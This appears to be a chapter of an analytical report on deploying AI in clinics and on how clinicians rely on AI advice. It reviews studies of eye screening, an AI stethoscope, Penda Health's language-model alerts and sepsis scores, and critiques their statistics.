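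For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the system. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to read, partly because nurses often had to take them in rooms they could not darken. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

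An accuracy score that covers only readable images leaves out the images the system rejects. If a system is right on 95% of the images it accepts but rejects 21%, it gives an immediate correct answer for only 0.79 × 0.95 = 75% of all images.

In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020, the screening system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. But it saved less specialist time than its accuracy would suggest, because a specialist re-read every image as a safeguard and nearly a third of the patients needed a referral, some only because their images were unreadable. The system still worked, so the National Academies went too far when they later cited it as one that proved "unusable" in real clinics.

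Google researchers did the fieldwork at the clinics, and the company's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes it as a way to learn how an algorithm might help or hinder care. Such fieldwork is cheap compared with a trial, and watching a nurse for a morning would have revealed the lighting problem.

### The AI stethoscope

An AI stethoscope looked easy to fit into British general practice because doctors could use it during an ordinary heart examination. It records 15 seconds of the heart's sounds and electrical activity. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no results for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) and valve disease.

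Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 UK practices to receive the stethoscope and training or to carry on as usual. The 96 practices with the stethoscope had about 702,000 registered patients, and the other 109 had about 851,000. After 12 months, the practices with the stethoscope were not detecting more heart failure than the others. Their detection rate was 0.94 times that of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

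By then, about 70% of the practices with the device rarely or never used it, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports that Kelshiker blamed extra steps and poor connections with electronic records. False alarms may also have put doctors off. Digital Health reports that a blood test or scan found no heart failure in two-thirds of the people the device had flagged for it.

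The researchers also compared patients whom a doctor had examined with the device with similar patients in the other practices. Detection in the examined patients was 2.33 times as high for heart failure, 3.45 times for atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times for valve disease. The BBC and the Guardian reported these figures in August 2025, after a conference presentation and months before the full paper came out.

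The comparison of examined patients is much weaker evidence, as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). Practices received the device at random, but doctors chose which patients to examine with it. Doctors are more likely to use the AI stethoscope on patients who are breathless or have swollen ankles, and more of these patients would have been diagnosed with heart disease anyway. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics, but a doctor's suspicion is never fully recorded. They also had enough data to include only about half of the examined patients, and the patients they were matched with had seen a clinician but had not necessarily had their hearts examined.

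A rough calculation gives another reason for doubt. Doctors made 12,725 examinations with the device, or about 1.8 for every 100 registered patients. If those patients had average risk, multiplying their heart-failure diagnoses by 2.33 would raise the practices' total by about 0.018 × 1.33 = 2.4%. The patients were probably at well above average risk, so the rise should have been larger. But the upper end of the confidence interval is a rise of only about 2%. The device may still help the patients whom doctors examine with it, though probably by less than the headline figures suggest.

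A manager deciding whether to buy the AI stethoscope needs the randomised result from TRICORDER, because it includes the practices that left the device unused. More evidence of accuracy would not change that result. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, describes a second study in which an AI stethoscope detected 92.3% of significant valve disease and an ordinary one detected 46.2%. Only 13 patients had audible valve disease. Trained study coordinators used the AI device in place of the patients' own doctors, so the study avoided the low use that had undermined TRICORDER. Dannii Dougherty of Australia's National Heart Foundation told Hinze that practices might do better to build the device into their record systems and reserve it for patients at higher risk.

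### Penda Health's first version

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, had more control over how its staff worked. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who are not doctors but can diagnose and prescribe after about three years of training. From 2019, Penda's record system gave them fixed reminders for some common conditions. Along with other improvements, the reminders helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90% within a year. But they covered only a small share of the problems patients came in with.

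In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, which sent visit notes, without the patient's identity, to an OpenAI language model and returned advice. Clinicians had to click a button and choose a type of feedback to get it. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reported use in about 60% of visits, possibly for a later period. Staff preferred short answers, and by September few chose the multi-paragraph version.

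Clinicians tended not to click for the AI's help when a case looked familiar. This saves time on easy cases, but a clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis also thinks the case is easy. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that clinicians' overconfidence will make a tool that helps only on request less effective, and recommended looking for alternatives.

Clicking did not always lead to a change, either. Clinicians' ratings of the advice were 99.5% positive. Yet *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 62% of 1,469 reviewed visits, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice, even though 99% of it agreed with local guidelines.

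When an AI fits better into the workflow, staff follow more of its bad advice as well as its good advice. In the same review, the AI made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of them (58%). The follow-up found no harm to patients from these recommendations. The AI's advice reduced only about a fifth of the risks already present in clinicians' own notes.

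### Alerts that run in the background

In the second version, in January 2025, Penda removed the button. The software now checked the notes whenever a clinician filled in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moved to another. A green tick meant no concerns. A yellow bell meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could open or ignore. A red alert covered the screen until the clinician acknowledged it, but the clinician did not have to change the decision.

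Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and it was awkward to take it back in front of the patient. Checking after each field avoided this, but when a clinician stopped typing to dismiss a red alert about an earlier field, the software treated the current field as finished. It then checked the half-written notes and produced another red alert. The engineers had to exclude these dismissals from the events that triggered a check.

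Penda set the alert thresholds by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or blood pressure, produced a red alert because a clinician can hardly choose tests without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history did so too. The complaints were reasonable, but satisfying them all would have meant a very different way of taking notes, so Penda made the rule more lenient. It also stopped the AI from asking for tests that its clinics did not offer. (Later sections deal with the arithmetic of false alarms and with monitoring after launch.)

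Without the green tick, clinicians who saw no alert did not know whether the check had finished, so they waited.

Some problems appeared only in live use. When Penda's staff sat with clinicians at every clinic, they saw responses arriving too late to be useful because the system had slowed down as more people used it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda had also chosen GPT-4o over models that reason for longer because it judged a fast answer more useful than a somewhat better one that came after the decision.

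Other problems came from how people worked. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, too late for an alert to help. No software update would have fixed this. Penda coached them to write during the visit, which was a big change for some.

### The "left in red" rate

To see whether clinicians were acting on the alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of any part of the notes was still red. If a clinician corrects a prescription after a red alert, the software checks again and will probably return yellow or green. A visit left in red means that the clinician did not see the alert, did not read it or chose not to follow it. Each of these needs a different remedy, so managers had to find out which had happened.

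They also needed a comparison group. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the others, it ran in shadow mode, recording alerts without showing them. At first, both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the alerts were having almost no effect. Without the shadow data, Penda might have mistaken the visits that ended in yellow or green for successes.

Penda then tried to change this. Respected clinicians at each clinic, known as peer champions, coached colleagues every week and discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. Managers showed each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked among their peers', which surprised many. Managers also praised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The clinicians with the highest rates improved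 least, and Korom and colleagues suspect that some had stopped paying attention.

The value of a low rate depends on how accurate the alerts are. Independent physicians found a significant diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red, compared with 21% where it ended in green. Red was therefore a useful signal, but more than half of the red diagnoses had no significant error. For the choice of tests, the colours did not help, since physicians found errors in about 30% of visits whatever the colour. A clinician who tries to turn every alert green will sometimes change a sound decision. Before rewarding a low rate, a manager should check that it tracks real errors in each category.

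### Two studies of the same tool

Korom and colleagues compared the two groups of clinicians over 39,849 visits, although the group totals they list add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the seven weeks after the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

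A separate randomised trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This is the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited against relying on process measures.

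| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with and without AI | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Visits or patients | 39,849 visits, 5,666 rated | 9,347 patients, 2,000 records rated |
| Extra effort to promote use | Coaching, personal scores and praise | No added incentives or enforcement |
| Quality of decisions | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high, and of an appropriate plan 1.71 times |
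| Patients, with and without AI | Not feeling better after eight days: 3.8% and 4.3%, not significant | Treatment failure: 2.2% and 2.0%, not significant |
| Median time with clinician, with and without AI | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes in both |
| Funder | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis | Gates Foundation |

Despite their different headline results, both studies found better-documented decisions but no clear benefit to patients. The improvement in decisions is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the gain may reflect fuller records rather than better care. Physicians in the 2025 study also often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement scores were between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

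Coaching probably helped, though the 2025 study cannot separate its effect from that of the better software. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool in the first month, before the coaching, and 12.7% lower afterwards. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and Penda was also fixing the slow responses and adjusting the thresholds during that first month.

Better decisions did not lead to fewer treatment failures. One explanation is that many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Rare outcomes are also hard to measure. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest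 effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

The comparison group may also have learned from the AI. All Penda's clinicians could use the first version in 2024, and some in the comparison group may have had the second version only days before the trial. Any lasting improvement in their work would have narrowed the difference between the two groups.

Another possibility is that clinicians did not act on enough of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

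Clinicians rejected the advice outright only 232 times, so at least 484 of the 716 responses that the panel considered unjustified came from clinicians who had followed it fully or in part. Ignored alerts were therefore not the main problem, and most of these 484 responses presumably left out something important. Both studies used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models, but a better model could not have fixed much of this because the experts already approved of most of the advice.

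Clinicians sometimes had good reasons to depart from the AI's advice. In the 2025 study, one complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Others asked for advice that took account of which drugs were available locally.

An alert could not influence every step from advice to treatment. Clinicians in the trial's AI group identified 1,447 patients as at risk of diabetes, but only 74 of them, or 5.1%, had a test. Without the AI, the rate was 5.8%. Before improving the advice, a clinic that wants to find more diabetes would do well to learn why so few at-risk patients get tested.

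### Why the raw and adjusted results point in different directions

Treatment failure in the trial was slightly more common with the AI, at 102 of 4,693 patients against 94 of 4,654. Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which means that the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. (The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not.)

This is probably because the two groups saw their patients at different clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the AI and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, 401 saw a clinician without it and 1,088 saw one with it. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse regardless of the AI's effect.

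An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk clinic | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) |
| High-risk clinic | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) |

The AI cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the AI because half of the patients in the AI group attend the high-risk clinic, compared with a fifth of the other patients. The trial's statistical model accounts for this by allowing each clinic and each clinician a different underlying failure rate. In effect, it compares clinicians who work at the same clinic.

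The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it does not show that the AI worked. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction in the odds of failure to a small increase. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are not 14 independent confirmations.

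Penda avoided most of the imbalance in the 2025 study by dividing clinicians within each clinic. A hospital group planning its own trial should do the same.

### Sepsis alerts

American hospitals had already faced many of these problems with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, built a sepsis score into its software. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that, at the threshold they tested, the score missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

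TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, became the standard contrast. It asked clinicians to assess each alert and confirm or dismiss it. In a 2022 study at five hospitals, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time.

This is encouraging, but it has the same weakness as the comparison of examined patients in TRICORDER. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and may have been quicker when the signs were clear or the ward was well staffed. The two studies also measured different things, since one tested a score's accuracy and the other compared deaths according to how staff responded.

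Epic revised its model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. A later Michigan study tested the original model. Using data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model scored a patient who would develop it higher than one who would not in only 62% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Using data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, it did little or no better than guessing. The model seems to have relied on tests and treatments that doctors had already ordered. An alert like that can look accurate over a whole hospital stay and still give doctors no new information.

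A hospital can catch this by scoring only the alerts that came before the first blood culture or antibiotic. It should also track what happens after each alert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes another sepsis study that measured how often alerts led to action and how many patients died, adjusting for how ill they were.

### Warning signs

A tool can fit well at first and stop fitting when the hospital changes around it. Yeow, Cleland and colleagues (2026), in *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, followed a chatbot at a hospital of about 2,000 beds in Southeast Asia from a successful pilot to its closure. Staff used it to look up rosters, drug information and guidelines, so it gave no advice on particular patients. The evidence comes from 16 interviews and the minutes of meetings at one hospital. Even so, most of what went wrong could happen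 to a diagnostic tool, and managers could have spotted it early:

- The new users have less need of the tool than the pilot's users did. In the emergency department, the chatbot had cut the time to find a roster from two or three minutes to under ten seconds. When the hospital extended it, the first licences went to senior doctors, many of whom already had the information on their office computers. Activations and queries rose fourfold after the project team switched to junior doctors, nurses and other staff who moved around the hospital.
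- The people who maintain the tool get nothing out of it. Staff in each department had to upload and update the chatbot's information on top of their usual work. Then the agency that ran the hospital's IT began to require approval for each upload and could not keep up with the requests, so the information went out of date.
- Another department changes how it stores its data. The pharmacy converted its spreadsheets to PDF files, which the chatbot could not read. Instead of answering a question about a drug, it could only send the whole file.
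- The hospital is about to replace a system that the tool depends on. Rosters were the information that users looked up most. Around July 2024 the hospital moved them to a new app that could not connect to the chatbot, for technical and regulatory reasons.
- Staff have an easier way to do the same thing. Several departments began sharing files through a mobile app that the hospital already required them to use.

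The hospital shut the chatbot down in February 2025, when low use no longer justified the cost of licences, hosting and support. Yeow and colleagues advise hospitals to find out, before installing an AI tool, which of their other systems are due to change, and to involve regulators from the start. For a diagnostic tool, hospitals should check the scanners and laboratory systems that supply its data as well as the record system that displays its advice.

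## Helping people tell good AI advice from bad

AI advice that arrives at the right moment can still do harm if it is wrong and the clinician follows it. If it is right and the clinician ignores it, it does no good. For any single piece of advice there are four possibilities:

| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
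| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance (a justified override) |

Filling in this table requires knowing the right answer, which nobody does when making the decision. A physician who follows wrong advice is unlucky rather than careless if nothing in the case shows that it is wrong. Automation bias is therefore narrower than over-reliance. It means following a recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

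Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, but a physician making an open-ended diagnosis can reject one wrong answer and choose another.

### How a 90%-accurate AI can end up in an 81%-accurate team

To match the accuracy of an AI that gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, a physician reviewing its answers has to be nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. A physician who overrides 4 of the AI's 10 wrong answers and 10 of its 90 right ones shows fairly good judgement, rejecting 40% of the wrong answers and only 11% of the right ones. But the team gets 80 + 4 = 84 out of 100 right, fewer than the 90 the AI gets alone.

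Real human-AI teams lost even more accuracy in one study. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, but the participants averaged 81%, nine percentage points below the AI.

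Because the question was yes-or-no, that score limits how often participants can have overridden the AI's correct answers. They must have overridden 21% of them if everyone caught the AI's one error, and about 10% if nobody did. The team did worse than its AI because participants overrode too many correct answers, whereas most worry about AI in medicine concerns over-reliance.

### Following wrong advice

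In the best-known experiment on over-reliance in radiology, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that seemed to come from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the suggestions were right on the first ten mammograms, to win the radiologists' confidence, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

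| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected radiologists from bad advice. The figures probably exaggerate the danger in practice, since the researchers made up the suggestions and hospital systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The table also compares good advice only with bad advice, so it doesn't show how many of those 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly alone.

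An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it tested the same readers under both conditions.

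Unlike these systems, chatbots present arguments in fluent prose, and physicians choose when to consult them. Qazi and colleagues tested whether over-reliance persists under those conditions in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

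That average includes three cases with sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those three cases, the average loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The loss may have been larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would mislead physicians. Sánchez cites an experiment that supports this. Physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. So the Qazi trial shows that bad advice misleads physicians, but not that it misleads them more when it comes from a machine. Hospitals still have a problem, because one chatbot can give the same bad advice to every physician who asks. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the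 errors outweigh the chatbot's benefits.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen Spanish family doctors hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant showed its suggestions on the screen, and in the rest it ran unseen in the background. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions made the same mistake in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. Automation bias therefore seems to explain only part of the 55.8%.

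Some cases simply mislead people and AI alike. The effect of showing the wrong suggestion is the difference of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. Overall the assistant helped. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. (The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.)

### Ignoring right advice

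*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, with an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

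The trial can't show that the whole gap came from physicians dismissing good advice. The researchers had refined the prompt for the model working alone, while the physicians wrote their own, so some of them may never have received the better answer. To fill in the two-by-two table, someone would have to compare each physician's answers with what the chatbot told that physician.

The evidence is more direct where everyone receives the same kind of advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read heart ultrasounds for a dangerously narrowed valve. None consistently accepted the AI's recommendation, and in general those who accepted more of it improved more, though only two improved significantly. Similarly, the 227 radiologists in the earlier trial gave the AI too little weight, so their accuracy did not improve. *Clinicians'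 Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) cites another example, a study of 223 dermatologists who followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but did not rely much on either.

Psychologists call this reluctance *algorithm aversion*. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reviews experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when its forecasts were better than human ones. Giving them a little control over the output made them more willing to use it. Other experiments have found the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*, particularly among people who are not experts in the task.

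In the same hospital, senior staff may ignore good AI advice while junior staff follow bad advice. Telling everyone to trust the AI more, or less, reduces one error but increases the other. A useful remedy has to widen the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

### A chatbot that compares two opinions

Several of the researchers behind the GPT-4 trial tried again with a different design. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself and then compare its analysis with the physician's. It listed where they agreed and disagreed, commented on each diagnosis and invited discussion. Seventy American physicians worked on the same six cases as in the earlier trial, with the same marking scheme:

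| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physician answers first, then sees the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physician sees the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians using either version did better than unaided physicians, with no significant difference between the two versions. They did not beat the AI alone, so the trial found augmentation without synergy. This was still better than the earlier trial, in which physicians gained almost nothing from a similar model.

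Everett and colleagues credit the new design, noting that unaided physicians and the model alone each scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but nobody randomised physicians between the trials, and about 32% of participants in the first were new to generative AI, compared with 8% in the second. The 75% comes from the first answers of physicians who later revised them with the AI. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so reconsidering may itself explain part of the seven-point gain.

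The AI also made some answers worse. Among physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### Forming a view first

People who see a suggestion before thinking about a case tend to stay close to that suggestion, an effect called anchoring. Making physicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's has not worked well as a remedy.

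In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. One reason may be that the AI was anchoring too, because physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The researchers had told the model to disregard the physician's view and analyze the case independently. Yet in a sample of these cases, its analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

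The heart-sound trial avoided this problem because the researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance. Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their minds. The other half saw the AI's answer first. After the first ten recordings, the researchers reduced the AI's accuracy to 60%, then 50%, then zero.

On the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, participants who had judged first scored 52% and the others 65%. In other words, those who had judged first ended up agreeing with a useless AI on 48% of recordings. Their unaided answers had not become significantly worse. Afterwards only 12.5% of all participants mentioned that the AI had deteriorated, and only 37.5% said so even when asked directly about changes. (On these recordings the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong picture, so the AI's errors may not be the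 only reason for the low scores.)

The participants' behaviour was more reasonable than it looks, because the researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. Suppose a physician who is right 80% of the time disagrees with such an AI on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the AI is right and the physician wrong in 0.96 × 0.20 = 19.2% of all cases, and the reverse is true in 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%. When they disagree, the odds are six to one in favour of the AI, so the physician should defer to it.

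The number of disagreements was the clue that something had gone wrong. An AI that is 96% accurate and a physician who is 80% accurate should disagree in 22.4% of cases. If the AI is always wrong, they disagree in 80%. Few people count disagreements while listening to heart sounds, but a computer can. Recording a physician's view before showing the AI's answer may therefore be worth the time, because it helps the hospital notice a fault even if it does not improve the physician's answers. A real fault would probably be subtler than a fall to zero accuracy, and so would take longer to detect.

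### Explanations

An explanation should help if people can check it against what they know. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, each of whom diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats:

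| Format | Accuracy of the AI's first choice | Gain over radiologists without AI | Wrong first choices that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

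Spitzer and colleagues' figures give only weak support for their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. When the AI's diagnosis was correct, they followed it in 90.8% of cases if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it was flawed. Radiologists who were checking the reasoning would have been warier of the flawed version.

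A simpler explanation is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step improved its answers, which helped the radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to cases where the AI's answer and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. In those cases, the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the group with five diagnoses scored 95.8%, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

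The finding about lists is more worrying. A list of five looks complete, so a radiologist may stop thinking of other possibilities. But the AI's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases in this format, and in four or five in the other formats, so a few unusual cases could explain much of the difference.

Sánchez is sceptical of explanations in general, because those generated after a prediction may not reflect how the software reached it. A persuasive explanation can raise trust without making errors easier to see. Sánchez also suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that advice helps most when it is easy to check. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a paragraph that argues for a diagnosis takes about as much work as making the diagnosis.

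### Confidence figures and warnings

A system can display its overall accuracy or how likely it is to be right on the case at hand. A physician who sees only the overall accuracy knows how often to expect errors but not which cases they will be in. The overall figure can also go out of date, as the 96% in the heart-sound trial did within minutes.

Case-specific warnings have more potential. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. A warning light comes on for 70 of the 100 errors and, mistakenly, for 90 of the 900 correct answers:

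| | AI right | AI wrong | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| No warning | 810 | 30 | 96% |

The physician can now accept the AI's answer on the 840 cases without a warning and decide the other 160 alone. If the physician gets 80% of those right, the team scores (810 + 128) / 1,000 = 93.8%, better than the AI's 90%. Cases with warnings are probably harder than average, so 80% may be optimistic, but the team still scores higher than the AI alone if the physician gets more than 56% of them right.

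In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning of this kind on 72 physicians with AI training. As in their 2025 trial, the physicians worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation.

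The researchers set the colour by averaging three confidence ratings for the recommendation, each from a language model made by a different company. According to the registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, red meant the average was below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange meant it was between that figure and 100%, and green meant all three ratings were 100%.

Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each, or roughly half of what physicians lost to planted errors in the 2025 trial. The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians, so the comparison is rough.

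It is the most promising result among the remedies. An important weakness is that the researchers inserted the errors by hand, which may have made them easy for capable models to spot. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models with similar training may make the same mistake and give the advice a green light. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the coloured light together, so it is unclear which helped. If the other models can reliably detect an error, it would be better to correct the advice before any physician sees it.

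Warnings also fail if people do not act on them, as the red alerts at Penda Health's clinics showed.

A physician's confidence is a poor guide to whether the AI's advice is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed autism with 62.5% accuracy when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track whether it was right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, nearly all the physicians said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident. A hospital that plans to weight human and AI judgements by confidence should therefore ask for the physician's confidence before showing the AI's answer.

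### Training

Every physician in both Qazi trials had training in AI, and in the first trial the course covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output. That course did not protect them from the planted errors. It may have reduced the errors' effect, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Experience with a faulty system may not teach people much either. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Physicians then treated patients and saw who recovered. The treatment worked equally well for both types of patient in the first experiment and did not work at all in the second. In both, the physicians gave it more often to the patients the AI had classified as sensitive and judged it more effective for them. Most physicians did not use the recoveries they saw to correct the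 AI's classification.

These physicians had to notice a pattern for themselves across many patients. Training might work better if someone showed them each wrong recommendation they had accepted and the evidence they had overlooked, but none of these trials tested that.

### Specialist advice for general cardiologists

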